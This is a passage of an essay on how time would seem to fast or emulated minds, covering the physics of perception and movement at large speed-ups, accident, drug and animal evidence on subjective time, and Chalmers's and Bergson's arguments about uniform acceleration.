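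The best-known modern version is Bostrom's. The blogger Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage from *Superintelligence*, in which a mind runs at *k* = 10,000 while a human friend drops his teacup. Bostrom has the cup descend "over the course of several hours", long enough for the fast mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At that speed, a one-metre fall would seem to last 75 minutes, and the cup would have to fall nearly six metres to take three hours. Bostrom's point that the friend would seem very slow still holds despite the error. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so more than half an hour would pass for the fast mind before the friend began to look alarmed.

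### What slow motion leaves out

These examples bring to mind a slow-motion film, which Lee (2013) uses in *Subjective Duration* to introduce the idea that time might pass at different rates for different creatures. A viewer can see a hummingbird's wings beat in slow motion, but not at normal speed. Lee suggests that some animals might always see the world in slow motion.

A slow-motion film shows the wings only because the camera took more pictures. If an ordinary film, shot at 24 pictures a second, is played a thousand times slower, each picture stays on the screen for 42 seconds and the wings are still a blur. A fast mind with ordinary eyes would have the same trouble. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that the light-sensitive cells in a human eye take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain, which at *k* = 1,000 would feel like 30 to 60 seconds.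 The mind would have plenty of time to think about what it saw, but it would see nothing that we don't. Mogensen also discusses accidents in which time seems to slow down. On one explanation, the victim's thoughts speed up but their sight gets no sharper.

Fast cameras would help, but their pictures would be dim. A camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures has a thousandth of the time to collect light for each one. At *k* = 1,000 a scene in full sunshine would look about as bright as a dim corridor does to us, and a well-lit office would look only slightly brighter than a garden under a full moon. At *k* = 1,000,000 the sunlit scene would be darker than the moonlit garden. The pictures would also be grainy, because light arrives in separate particles, and when few arrive their number varies noticeably from one spot to the next. The mind could use brighter lamps or a bigger lens.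 To make up for a factor of a thousand, a pupil 3 millimetres wide would have to grow to about 9.5 centimetres. The mind could also add successive pictures together, but it would then lose the fine detail in time that the fast camera was meant to capture.

Wells seems to have anticipated the problem. Gibberne assures the narrator that vision depends on the "length of vibration, and not of multitude of impacts". He is right that colour depends on the wavelength of the light, and so would not change, but brightness does depend on the number of impacts.

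An ear that worked a thousand times faster than ours would have fewer sounds to hear. Human hearing covers about 20 to 20,000 vibrations a second, so the faster ear would cover 20,000 to 20 million. Bats and some machines make sounds near the bottom of that range. But near a million vibrations a second, air absorbs most of the energy within several centimetres, so the fast mind could hear such sounds only from very close by. Von Baer wondered whether his 42-minute people might hear light, but conceded that light vibrates far too quickly even for them.

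A fast mind would also struggle to move a body at its own speed. Doing the same movement in a thousandth of the time takes a million times the force, because the limb has to reach a thousand times the speed in a thousandth of the time. Moving a one-kilogram bag half a metre in half a second takes about 8 newtons, but moving it in half a millisecond takes 8 million, roughly the weight of two fully loaded jumbo jets. In Wells's *The New Accelerator*, the characters run along the seafront at two or three miles a second, and friction with the air turns Gibberne's linen trousers brown. Wells understates the heating, because even a stroll would take them along at four times the speed of sound, and the air piling up against them would be almost a thousand degrees hotter than the air around it.

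An ordinary body would avoid the heat by being slow. Reaching for a cup would take eight minutes of the mind's time, with the first ten seconds or more spent waiting for the nerve signal to reach the hand. Sandberg (2018) uses the term "cybernetic gaps" for the growing difference in speed between computation and control, which he thinks will make it harder for people to control fast technology. A fast mind in an ordinary body would have the reverse problem, because the mind would be much too fast for the body it controls.

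### Smaller bodies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson proposes that faster minds should have smaller bodies. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section and a limb's weight on its volume, so a limb with every dimension halved can accelerate twice as fast. It also has half as far to go, so the movement takes half the time. By this rule, a body suited to *k* = 1,000 would be a thousandth of normal height, or about 1.7 millimetres. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, attributes to Bostrom the similar idea that a very fast mind might cope with its slow surroundings by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

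The tiny body would move at a pace that suited its owner, but its absolute speed would be no greater than ours, so it would not catch fire. Gravity, however, does not shrink with the body. If this person dropped a tiny cup from a waist height of one millimetre, it would take 14 milliseconds to land, which is 14 seconds of processing time. Gravity would therefore seem a thousand times weaker than it does to us, and air resistance would slow the cup further. Walking depends on weight to bring the foot down, so the tiny person would need another way to move around.

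The eyes would be much worse. A pupil three thousandths of a millimetre wide spreads light out so badly that the person could not tell two objects apart if they appeared closer together than the width of a fist held at arm's length. It would also let in only a millionth as much light as a human pupil, on top of the thousandfold loss from shorter exposures. Nobody knows how to fit the hardware for a human mind into a body the size of a flea, so the mind would have to run on a computer elsewhere and steer the body by radio. At *k* = 1,000, the light-delay limit would keep that computer within about 15 kilometres of the body. Hanson's rule matches the muscles to the mind, but the person would still need an external camera to see well, perhaps a large, fast one fixed to the wall.

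### When slow becomes still

At a high enough speedup, the world would look still rather than slow. At *k* = 60, the second hand of a clock would seem to move as slowly as the minute hand does for us, and most people can just about see a minute hand move if they stare at it from close up. At *k* = 720, it would seem as slow as the hour hand, which nobody sees move.

People stop seeing movement at somewhere around one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) per second, provided there is something stationary nearby to compare. If the same limit holds for a fast mind in processing time, then

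factor at which a thing looks still = its speed across the field of view ÷ slowest visible speed.

The distance matters as well as the speed, since something far away crosses the field of view more slowly.

| Moving object | Speed and distance | Looks still above about |
|---|---|---|
| Second hand of a wall clock | 1.6 cm a second, 1 metre away | *k* = 50 |
| Person walking past | 1.4 metres a second, 5 metres away | *k* = 1,000 |
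| Car in town | 50 km an hour, 10 metres away | *k* = 5,000 |
| Teacup about to land | 4.4 metres a second, 2 metres away | *k* = 8,000 |
| Rifle bullet | 900 metres a second, 10 metres away | *k* = 300,000 |

There is no single speed-up at which everything freezes, but a scene on a human scale would freeze somewhere in the low thousands. James's being, sped up a thousandfold, can only infer that animals move. That is about right for someone strolling by more than five metres away, though the being would still see a hand waved in front of its face. Wells describes the tops of a carriage's wheels as perceptibly moving, which is correct because they travel at twice the speed of the carriage. He also describes the conductor's jaw moving at the start of a yawn, but at that speed-up it would open about as fast as the tip of an hour hand moves, which is too slow to see.

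At *k* = 10,000 and from two metres away, Bostrom's falling teacup would move too slowly to see, even in the last and fastest part of its fall. The fast mind in his example would notice the fall only when it looked up from a scientific paper and found the cup lower than before.

The speeds, distances and quantities of light in these examples follow from physics once *k* is given, and would be the same for a fast machine with no conscious experience. The slowest visible speed, however, depends on human eyes and brains, and the table assumes that it scales with *k*. This would probably be true of an exact emulation with suitably fast cameras, since it would process the pictures in the same steps as we do. A mind designed differently might detect much slower movement by comparing each picture with one it had stored an hour earlier.

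Physics is less able to settle whether the cup would *feel* slow, because that depends on what makes time seem long. The writers who imagined these scenes gave their human observers different moods. Von Baer thought that nature would be bleak and boring for his shortest-lived people. Wells's narrator laughs at the first frozen people he meets, then finds them disgusting, and later exults in his advantage over the crowd on the seafront. Bostrom's observer calmly takes a nap. These writers can't all be right about what a fast mind would feel, and the arithmetic doesn't favour any of them.

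### What would fill the time

A mind at *k* = 1,000 that depended on the street outside for entertainment would get very little. It could make a time-lapse film, as people do with plants. The film would show pedestrians walking at a normal pace, but each minute of it would take 16 hours and 40 minutes of processing time to record. While it waited, the mind would have its memories, its thoughts and whatever it could read. Kurzweil's George was counting on the Internet. A person reading the English Wikipedia, which has roughly five billion words, at an ordinary speed and without breaks would need about 40 years. The fast mind would finish it in two weeks of clock time, or in 21 minutes at *k* = 1,000,000.

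Simulated surroundings would seem to move at normal speed if a computer ran them at the same factor as the mind. A simulated cup would fall in 0.45 seconds of processing time, speech would sound like speech, and the light could be as bright as the programmer liked. The person inside would see things in slow motion only if she looked out at the real world through a camera. To keep up with her, a display that needs 60 pictures a second for us would need 60,000 at *k* = 1,000.

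She could also have company, as von Baer realised. To his 42-minute people, only their fellow human beings would seem truly alive, because only they would move and speak at the right pace. Wells's narrator says the frozen street did not frighten him, and supposes this was because he had a companion. But fast minds would have to live close together to converse normally. People usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second before replying. At *k* = 1,000 light can make a round trip within that gap only if the speakers are no more than 30 kilometres apart, and at *k* = 1,000,000 no more than 30 metres. Between London and New York the delay would be at least 37 seconds at the lower speed, which is awkward but bearable. At the higher speed it would be more than ten hours, so friends in the two cities would do better to exchange written messages.

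## Do people or animals already experience time at different speeds?

No accelerated mind exists to study, so the nearest evidence comes from people who say that time slowed down for them and from animals whose senses are quicker than ours. If some of them really do have more experience per second, an accelerated mind would be an extreme case of something that already happens.

### Accidents and falls

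The Swiss geologist Albert Heim published the first study of the subject in 1892, after surviving a fall from a precipice. He wrote that he thought and felt more in the five to ten seconds of the fall than he could have told in ten times as many minutes. Taken literally, 50 to 100 minutes of material in five to ten seconds is a 600-fold speed-up, but telling takes longer than thinking. A person can take in a photograph in under a second and then need several minutes to describe it. Heim also collected reports from other climbers. According to *When Seconds Turn into Minutes* (Taylor, 2020), nearly all of them remembered very rapid thought, which they put at about a hundred times more intense than usual.

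Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti gathered accounts from a wider range of survivors in two studies, in 1976 and 1977. One survivor, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though he knew it had taken a few seconds. In both studies, about three-quarters of the participants said that time had slowed down. The effect was more common among people who thought they were about to die, and it seemed to require a sudden event, since seriously ill hospital patients did not report it. It is less clear how many participants also remembered thinking faster. Taylor puts the figure at around a third, while Mogensen says that a majority did in the 1977 study. The discrepancy matters because some philosophers attribute the slowing of time to faster thinking.

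All of these people described the event afterwards, and nobody had timed it. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) looked for a sign of slow motion that they could measure while people were frightened. If fear made people see as a slow-motion camera does, they should be able to make out a flicker that is normally too fast for them to see.

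The researchers built a wrist display that alternates a digit with its negative image. When the images alternate slowly, anyone can read the digit, but above a certain rate they blend into a uniform patch. The researchers measured that rate for 20 volunteers, set the display slightly faster, and dropped them backwards off a tower. The volunteers fell 31 metres into a net in 2.49 seconds. Based on the group averages, those dropped by day needed vision about 15 per cent faster than normal to read the digits in mid-air, and those dropped at night needed it to be about 22 per cent faster.

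The falling volunteers read the digits no better than people who did the same test on the ground, yet the fall seemed long to them. Before jumping, seven volunteers watched somebody else jump, then imagined their own fall and timed it with a stopwatch. Their average was 2.17 seconds. After jumping, they timed the fall again from memory, and the average rose 36 per cent to 2.96 seconds. If their vision had sped up by the same 36 per cent, they should have scored 79 per cent on the digits, but they scored far less.

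The 36 per cent figure is shaky because it comes from seven people and compares an imagined fall with a remembered one. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds, and the volunteers' estimates were 13 per cent too short before the jump and 19 per cent too long after it. The vision result is more convincing because it involved more people and did not depend on anyone's estimate of time.

### Was only the memory stretched?

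Stetson and colleagues concluded that the slowing happens in memory. On their account, the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional memory, helps to store a frightening event in unusual detail, and people later take that detail as a sign that the event was long. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it, since nobody measured how much the volunteers remembered. The experiment does count against the idea that everything in the mind speeds up together. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips both hold that thought speeds up but eyesight does not, which would also explain why the volunteers could not read the digits.

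Steve Taylor, a psychologist at Leeds Beckett University, rejects the memory explanation. He objects that the jump was not a real emergency, because the volunteers knew what was coming, had watched others do it and could see the net. The fall also seemed only a third longer, whereas in some crashes seconds seem like minutes. He may well be right that the jump was too safe to produce the full effect, but then nobody has tested the full effect, and it is hard to see how anyone ethically could.

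Taylor's own evidence is written reports. In 2020 he analysed 74 of them from 60 people, including 40 about accidents and emergencies. The most common theme was calm or some other good feeling, which appeared in 61 of the 74. His most striking case comes from an earlier set of 22 reports. A truck ran over a cyclist less than half a second after she hit the ground. She remembered that in between she had prepared herself for life as a paraplegic, pictured herself in a wheelchair at university dances, and thought about how her parents would have to share a hospital room. She said it felt like about 40 seconds, which would mean a speed-up of at least 80 times.

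Taylor argues that extra memories might make an event seem longer but cannot explain a train of thought like the cyclist's. Stetson and colleagues' version of the memory explanation does have this gap. However, both the half-second and the 40 seconds are her own figures, and some of the thoughts may have come to her as she lay on the road. Taylor and Arstila also argue that more detailed memories of accidents would have given us no evolutionary advantage. That seems wrong, because an animal that remembers exactly how it nearly died is less likely to do the same thing again.

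Taylor's later work makes a larger claim. *In the slow zone* (Taylor, 2024) describes moments that expand 10 to 40 times, and attributes 54 per cent of the reports he has collected to accidents and 10 per cent to sport. *Time expansion experiences* (Taylor, 2025) adds an unpublished poll covering 280 experiences. In 87 per cent of cases the person believed that the expansion was real and happened at the time, in 10 per cent they were undecided, and in under 3 per cent they thought it was an illusion. The poll shows how convincing the experience is, but it cannot settle the dispute, because a person whose memory had stretched the event would be just as sure. Taylor found his 2020 participants by asking on social media for occasions when time had slowed down drastically, so their reports do not show how often people have accidents without time seeming to slow.

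One case in the 2025 essay is easier to check. A man on LSD looked at his phone's stopwatch and saw the hundredths of a second go by as slowly as seconds normally do. Many phone screens show only 60 images a second, so they would skip 40 of every 100 hundredths. If his phone had such a screen, he can't have seen every hundredth go by. Time presumably did feel slower to him, but not because he saw more in each second.

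### Timing a dream

People on drugs report some of the largest distortions of time. *Time Distortions*, a review of clinical cases, describes a physician named Šerko who took mescaline for an experiment in the early twentieth century and thought an hour had passed when it had been 20 minutes. *Narrative Experiences of Esketamine-Induced Dissociation in Patients with Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) covers interviews with 36 patients who took esketamine, an anaesthetic-like drug, for depression. Of these, 21 described marked changes in their sense of time. One remembered whole conversations that seemed to have taken hours, but came round to find that ten minutes had passed.

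To find out whether hours of conversation can fit into ten minutes, researchers would have to time a stretch of thought as it happens. They have done this with lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can carry out a plan they made while awake. The sleeping body is mostly paralysed, but the eyes still move, so the dreamer can mark the start and end of a task with an agreed pattern of eye movements, which electrodes near the eyes record.

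Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl (2004) asked five practised lucid dreamers to count and do squats, both awake and in dreams. Counting took about as long in dreams as it did awake, while dreamed squats took 44.5 per cent longer than real ones. These dreams therefore ran at normal speed or somewhat slower. Five people is a very small sample, and counting makes for an uneventful dream, but this is the only evidence here in which researchers timed the inner event as it happened.

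A dream can *cover* years in a few minutes, as a film does, by leaving most of them out. The patient's conversations may have worked the same way, with a few remarks and a strong impression that many others had come before them.

### How long it lasted and how fast it went

Psychologists study judged duration by asking people how long something lasted, and felt duration by asking how fast time seemed to pass. The answers are often largely unrelated. Sylvie Droit-Volet and John Wearden (2016) asked people during their daily lives how fast time seemed to be passing, and tested their estimates of short durations. The two were unrelated. According to Mogensen, Droit-Volet and colleagues found the same in 2017 for tones lasting up to half a minute, but found a relationship for longer intervals. Mood was a better guide to how fast time seemed to pass, since people in a good mood tended to say it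 was passing quickly and people in a bad mood tended to say it was passing slowly.

People who report that time went quickly or slowly may not be describing a feeling. Wearden and colleagues argued in 2014 that people who say an evening flew by have often just looked at a clock, seen that it was later than they thought, and concluded that time went quickly. Such reports are also hard to use for comparing different minds. Mogensen points out that people call time slow or fast by comparison with what is usual for them, so a hummingbird would probably find its ordinary day neither slow nor fast.

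How people judge a duration also depends on whether they know beforehand that they will be asked about it. In the studies that Matthews and Meck review in *Temporal Cognition*, people who know attend to time as it passes, while people asked by surprise seem to work out the duration from what they remember happening. This probably explains why a week of sightseeing can rush by and still seem long afterwards.

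These judgements also vary in direction when the danger is real. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026) describes a study by Campbell and Bryant in which novice skydivers who felt more fear judged their jump to have lasted longer, and those who felt more excitement judged it shorter. The title of a 2020 laboratory study gives its result as *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*.

Experimenters can make something seem to last longer without frightening anyone. They show the same picture, such as a shoe, several times and then show an unexpected one, such as a clock. The unexpected picture seems to last longer, even though every picture is on the screen for the same time. This is called the oddball illusion, and it also works with sounds. Eagleman, Tse and colleagues report in *Time and the Brain* that the stretching takes hundreds of milliseconds to peak, and that Peter Tse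 and his collaborators take this as evidence that a shift of attention causes it.

Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman (2007) used the illusion to test whether a viewer's whole experience slows down when one thing seems to last longer. They played a tone, or showed a flickering light, at the same time as the oddball. On a slowed-down recording, pitch falls and flicker slows. If the same thing had happened to a viewer who saw a picture as lasting 12 per cent longer, the pitch should have dropped by about a whole tone, which most people would notice. The picture did seem longer, but the pitch did not drop and the flicker did not slow.

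In a third experiment, described by Eagleman and colleagues, people watched slow-motion films of natural movement and judged the length of a flash that appeared during the film. They judged it shorter than the same flash in a film at normal speed. The effect occurred only when viewers could predict the movements from ordinary physics, which suggests that the brain adjusts its sense of time so that falling and swinging objects look right. An emulated person might adjust in the same way to a world that moved a little too slowly, but no one knows whether the adjustment could cope with a factor of a thousand.

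Some people report that everyone around them appears to move in fast-forward for a while. White (2025), in *The curious case of the fast feelers*, suggests that they perceive the movement at the ordinary rate but then register it as having been fast. He proposes that the brain keeps a brief record of what it has just perceived, with markers for when each thing happened, and that in these people the markers are wrong. This hypothesis has not been tested directly, but it shows how someone could sincerely report that the world was moving at the wrong speed while their mind ran at its usual speed.

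### Flies, flycatchers and flicker

Animals can't describe how fast time seems to pass, so researchers measure the speed of their senses. The usual measure is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Mogensen gives about 60 flickers a second (60 hertz) for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. By this measure, the flycatcher's vision is about 2.4 times as fast as ours, and the insects' is 3 to 6 times as fast. Assassin flies need 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, and they complete a hunt in about a quarter of a second.

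Kevin Healy and colleagues (2013) compared flicker fusion frequencies in 34 vertebrate species. The frequencies tended to be higher in small animals and in animals with a fast metabolism. This makes sense because a small body can turn quickly enough to make use of fast vision, and a fast metabolism can supply the large amount of energy that fast vision uses.

Jason Schukraft (2020) drew a bolder conclusion in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes studying how charities should divide their money between species. He estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that species experience time differently enough to matter morally. Based on 13 possible measures, drawn from nervous systems, reaction times and the senses, he thought that typical rates of experience differ by no more than a factor of a hundred across the animal kingdom, with humans somewhere near the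 middle. That would put the fastest animals at about ten times our rate. For songbirds and honeybees he gave a range of 2 to 10 times our rate.

Schukraft infers that time seems to pass at different rates for different creatures because this seems to him the best explanation of the evidence. He allows that the rate might be the same for all of them, and he does not claim that anyone has measured an animal's experience. His 70 per cent is a personal estimate and doesn't follow from a calculation.

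Flicker fusion shows how finely a visual system divides time. An animal that sees a lamp flicker at 146 hertz detects changes that we miss, but this is much weaker evidence that its seconds feel longer than ours. In the free-fall experiment, for example, volunteers tested at night could read digits that alternated about 40 per cent faster than those tested by day could manage, probably because the lights stood out better in the dark rather than because seconds felt longer at night.

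The measure also depends on where in the nervous system researchers take it. Stetson and colleagues note that some cells in a cat's retina follow flicker at 95 to 120 hertz, and that cells deep in the visual cortex of primates follow complex pictures at 72 hertz. Cells can therefore follow flicker that the animal may see as steady light. Many of the animal figures, especially for insects, come from recordings of the eye, so they give only an upper limit on the flicker rate the animal can see.

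Human vision also has different speeds for different tasks. In one test, a patch alternates between red and green while bars next to it alternate between horizontal and vertical. Eagleman and colleagues report that people can tell whether red goes with horizontal only if the display changes fewer than about six times a second. The same people can see a lamp flicker at nearly ten times that rate. If flicker fusion gave the pace of experience, the red-and-green test would give a different pace for the same person at the same moment.

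### Does perception come in frames?

Comparing species would be easier if conscious perception came in separate frames, like a film, because one could then count each creature's frames per second. Von Baer made an early estimate of this kind when he put the number of moments of life in a second at six to ten.

The best-known recent evidence for frames comes from *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019). The experimenters showed people two streams of lines spreading outwards from the centre of a screen. In one line the lower half was slightly out of place. Viewers saw the same displacement in all the later lines of the stream, although these were straight. When the experimenters displaced a second line, the two displacements merged, and viewers could not report them separately even if they tried. This merging occurred over up to 450 milliseconds.

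Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, take such results to mean that the brain processes what it sees continuously and unconsciously for a substantial time, then produces a single conscious percept. If each percept takes 450 milliseconds, a person would have about two a second. We could still see rapid flicker. In an earlier version of the theory, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, proposed that the unconscious stage works at high speed and labels the features it finds, including their duration. A percept could then represent a lamp as flickering without itself flickering. If they are right, a fly's 350 hertz might tell us only about its unconscious processing, not about how often its experience changes.

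Other researchers look for the frames in the brain's electrical rhythms, especially the alpha rhythm, which runs at about ten cycles a second. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes if the beeps are close enough together. *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* (2015) found that people with a slower alpha rhythm have the illusion at longer gaps between the beeps. The correlation was fairly strong, at 0.7.

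Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, tried to change the rhythm directly. They taught 18 people to recognise an interval of 600 milliseconds, then passed a weak alternating current through their scalps while they judged whether other intervals matched it. The current alternated at each person's own alpha frequency, or two cycles a second above or below it. Faster currents made the intervals seem longer, as expected if the rhythm acts as a clock. But the alpha rhythm runs at roughly ten cycles a second, so a shift of two is only about 20 per cent, and such currents do not always change the rhythm. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* describes a similar experiment in which the current changed it in only 6 of 12 participants.

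Two frames a second and ten a second can't both be the rate of conscious perception. Rufin VanRullen, who has done much to revive the idea of periodic perception, argues in *Perceptual Cycles* that there are several rhythms, which may depend on the sense, the task and the part of the brain. This fits the evidence better than a single rate, but it means that no one number describes how many frames a second a person perceives.

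White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, doubts that perception comes in frames at all. He finds that the evidence does not consistently support any particular frame duration, and that a rhythm in the brain does not necessarily produce a rhythm in experience. Frames would also require a way to pass information from one to the next and a way to store information that arrives too late for the current frame. He does not claim to have refuted the idea. In a letter to the journal *Inference*, he adds that the 450 milliseconds was the longest average for any individual in the experiment, so Herzog and colleagues based their estimate on an extreme case.

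### From ten to a thousand

Even if all these sensory differences were differences in experienced time, they would be small compared with those predicted for fast minds. The fastest insect eyes see a flickering light as steady once it reaches 350 hertz. For an emulated person at *k* = 1,000 with a camera to match, the threshold would be 60,000 hertz. Schukraft's fastest animals, at about ten times the human rate, would still be a hundred times slower than that person, and the emulations Kurzweil imagined would be a thousand times faster than that person. Reports of crashes and drug trips include larger figures than those for animals, but nobody has confirmed any of them with a clock.

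The animals also differ from us in much more than speed. A honeybee has about a million neurons, for example, so comparing bees with humans cannot show what happens when the same mind runs at two speeds.

The closest thing to a uniform speed-up of the brain is probably a fever. In the 1930s the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland was looking after his sick wife, who complained that he had been out of the room for much longer than he had. He asked her to count to 60 at what felt like one number per second, and found that the higher her temperature, the faster she counted. Biological reactions typically run two to three times faster for every ten degrees, so three degrees of fever would speed them up throughout the brain by roughly 20 to 40 per cent. That is a *k* of about 1.4 at most, so using fever to predict what *k* = 1,000 would be like requires a very large extrapolation. Even the speed-up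 from fever is only approximately uniform, because different reactions respond differently to heat.

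## If everything in a mind ran faster, would it notice?

Hoagland's wife could tell something was wrong because only she had a fever. If her husband's errands had sped up as much as her counting, he would have come back when she expected him.

The usual view is that an emulated person would notice nothing if engineers ran both her and her simulated surroundings on a faster clock.

### The same steps in less time

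A digital emulation moves forward in steps. At each step, the computer works out the next state of the brain and the next state of the surroundings from the present state of both:

next brain state = *F*(brain state, state of surroundings)

next state of surroundings = *G*(state of surroundings, brain state).

The rules *F* and *G* depend on how much simulated time a step covers, say 0.1 milliseconds, and not on how long the computer takes to calculate it. If two runs start from the same states and use the same rules (and the same random numbers, if the model needs any), they will agree after one step, therefore after two, and so on to the end. A simulated hour takes 36 million steps. The computer completes them in an hour at normal speed and in 3.6 seconds at *k* = 1,000, but the state after step 18 million is the same in both runs.

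Suppose the emulated woman with the simulated house and garden sits down with a book at two o'clock. At step 18 million, her kitchen clock shows half past two in every run. She has read the same number of pages, her tea has cooled by the same amount and her simulated heart has beaten the same number of times. If a friend in the simulated kitchen asks how the afternoon is going, she gives the same answer in the same words.

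Her memory would not help her either. Suppose the engineers ran her at normal speed yesterday and turned *k* up to 1,000 during breakfast this morning. To notice the change, she would have to compare today with her memory of yesterday. But her memories are part of her brain state, which holds no trace of how fast the hardware ran yesterday, so the two days would seem to pass at the same speed.

She could find out only from something that had not accelerated with her, such as a radio tuned to a real station or the computer's own clock. A fault might also give her a clue. If the chips overheated and corrupted part of the garden, she would probably notice the damage, though not the speed itself.

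The argument establishes what she will say, do and remember. It follows that she will believe an hour has passed, which is her judged duration. Mogensen starts from the same fact in his case of Simone and her digital copies, which is about welfare. Showing that the hour would also *feel* the same requires a further principle that links experience to the steps.

### Chalmers's principle

The best-known principle of this kind comes from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), which argues that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation, in the corresponding state, has experiences of exactly the same quality. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. A description of it lists the parts, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs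 and the previous states of all the parts. The parts can be neurons, silicon chips or anything else that follows the rules.

On this definition, the organisation includes the order of events but not their duration in seconds, because the rules refer only to previous states. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012, written in 1993) lists changes that leave the organisation intact, such as moving the system, stretching it, swapping small parts for others that do the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. The list also includes any other change that preserves the pattern of interaction, which seems to cover a uniform speed-up.

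Relative timing matters because some neurons fire only if two signals arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. If engineers speed up only one signal, the neuron may not fire, which would change the pattern of activity. The pattern stays the same if they speed up both signals and the neuron by the same factor.

How the principle applies to a fast mind that deals with the outside world is less clear. Chalmers wants the organisation described in enough detail to determine behaviour. At *k* = 1,000, a person who usually replies after a fifth of a second would reply after a fifth of a millisecond, which is different behaviour by the wall clock but the same by the simulation's clock. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) restates the principle so that the two systems must be in corresponding states at corresponding times. The fast run falls out of step with the slow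 one almost at once if times are matched by seconds elapsed, but never does if they are matched by steps completed. Chalmers's definition favours counting steps, but anyone who thinks clock time matters to experience will prefer to count seconds.

Chalmers's argument for the principle is therefore more useful here than the definition. He imagines a silicon circuit that produces an experience of blue where the neurons it copies produce an experience of red. A surgeon installs the circuit next to the neurons, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or back. But because the two circuits do exactly the same job, the person would never notice or remark on the change. Chalmers finds this too strange to believe, and concludes that the two circuits produce the same experience.

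The switch could also be a speed dial that an engineer turns from 1 to 1,000 and back while the woman reads. If time felt different at the two settings, her experience would stretch and shrink without her being able to notice, and Chalmers's reasoning would rule that out too.

The argument is weaker for time than for colour, though. When the dial is at 1,000, reading that would normally take half an hour takes 1.8 seconds by the wall clock. Everybody agrees that her experience of reading takes 1.8 seconds of clock time and that she can't detect this. So she can't detect at least one fact about the timing of her experience, and somebody who thinks felt duration follows clock time will say that she can't detect felt duration either.

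Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers a different argument, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips one at a time. If the final all-silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience might fade along the way. Halfway through, the person might sit at a basketball game complaining of a throbbing headache while feeling only a mild twinge, and be wrong in the same way about every colour and sound. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational person could be so out of touch with their own experience. He also thinks it unlikely that replacing one particular neuron would make consciousness vanish.

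If engineers raised *k* a little at a time instead, the same argument would suggest that a fast mind is conscious. Otherwise its experience would have to fade while it went on describing everything as vivid, or vanish suddenly at some arbitrary speed such as *k* = 614. But the argument doesn't show how long anything would feel. Mogensen thinks the original version can be resisted, because it may be indeterminate whether a brain that is half silicon still has brain activity, and so whether its owner is conscious. In that case, nobody has a faded experience. Speeding up a mind replaces none of its parts, so this reply would apply to a fast mind only if conscious activity had to run at roughly a certain rate.

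### Bergson's shortened day

The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought that people would notice. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he imagined that every movement in the universe became two or three times as fast. Astronomers would not have to change their equations, he argued, because the *t* in them only counts how often one thing happens while another happens, such as how many times the Earth turns while it goes once round the Sun. Those counts would stay the same. People could not measure the change, but he thought they would sense that less experience than usual had built up between sunrise and sunset.

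Bergson was right about the physics, as long as light and the atoms inside the clocks speed up along with everything else. His claim about consciousness depends on whether brains speed up too. If everything except people's brains doubles its speed, they will certainly notice, because a reader who normally gets through 200 pages in a day will get through only 100. But then a physicist could also detect the change, by comparing the Sun's motion with the reader's pace. If brains accelerate too, the reader finishes the usual 200 pages and remembers a day of the usual length.

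Bergson had a reason to resist this, because he argued in *Matter and Memory* (1896) that the brain does not store memories. For him, consciousness might therefore keep its own pace while the brain sped up. Suppose engineers run an emulated woman's simulated day at twice the normal speed and ask her at sunset whether it seemed short. Speaking is a movement, and the steps of the emulation determine it, so she will give the same answer as she would at normal speed. If she did have Bergson's vague impression of a shortened day, it could not affect anything she said, wrote or did.

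Bergson accepted part of this, writing that the change would not make itself felt outside consciousness. But an impression with no effects could never be the reason anyone reported it, and "noticing" ordinarily means more than having such an impression. His claim is not incoherent, but nobody who underwent the change could provide evidence for it.

### What a program leaves out

Other critics object to describing a mind as a series of steps. The standard abstract model of a computer is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules. Mogensen points out that the model doesn't represent how long the machine spends in one state or takes to reach the next, so the same calculation could take a second or a century.

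In 1995, Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port argued that this makes computation a poor model of the mind. Thinking happens in real time, so a full account of it has to describe how mental processes unfold as well as which ones occur. They preferred dynamical models, which describe continuous change with equations. Weiskopf (2004) notes in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that dynamical models include time from the start, whereas symbolic models need extra assumptions about how long each operation takes.

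Andy Clark, Gualtiero Piccinini and Weiskopf himself replied that there is nothing wrong with adding those assumptions. Psychologists do it routinely. In 1966 Saul Sternberg gave people a short list of digits to remember and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their answers, which suggested that they checked the digits one after another. A model with one step per digit, plus the assumption that each step takes about 38 milliseconds, describes this very well. Miłkowski (2011) treats timing as a property of the physical system that carries out a computation. He thinks timing is crucial to research on cognition, and that Chalmers's account of computation is too narrow for such research.

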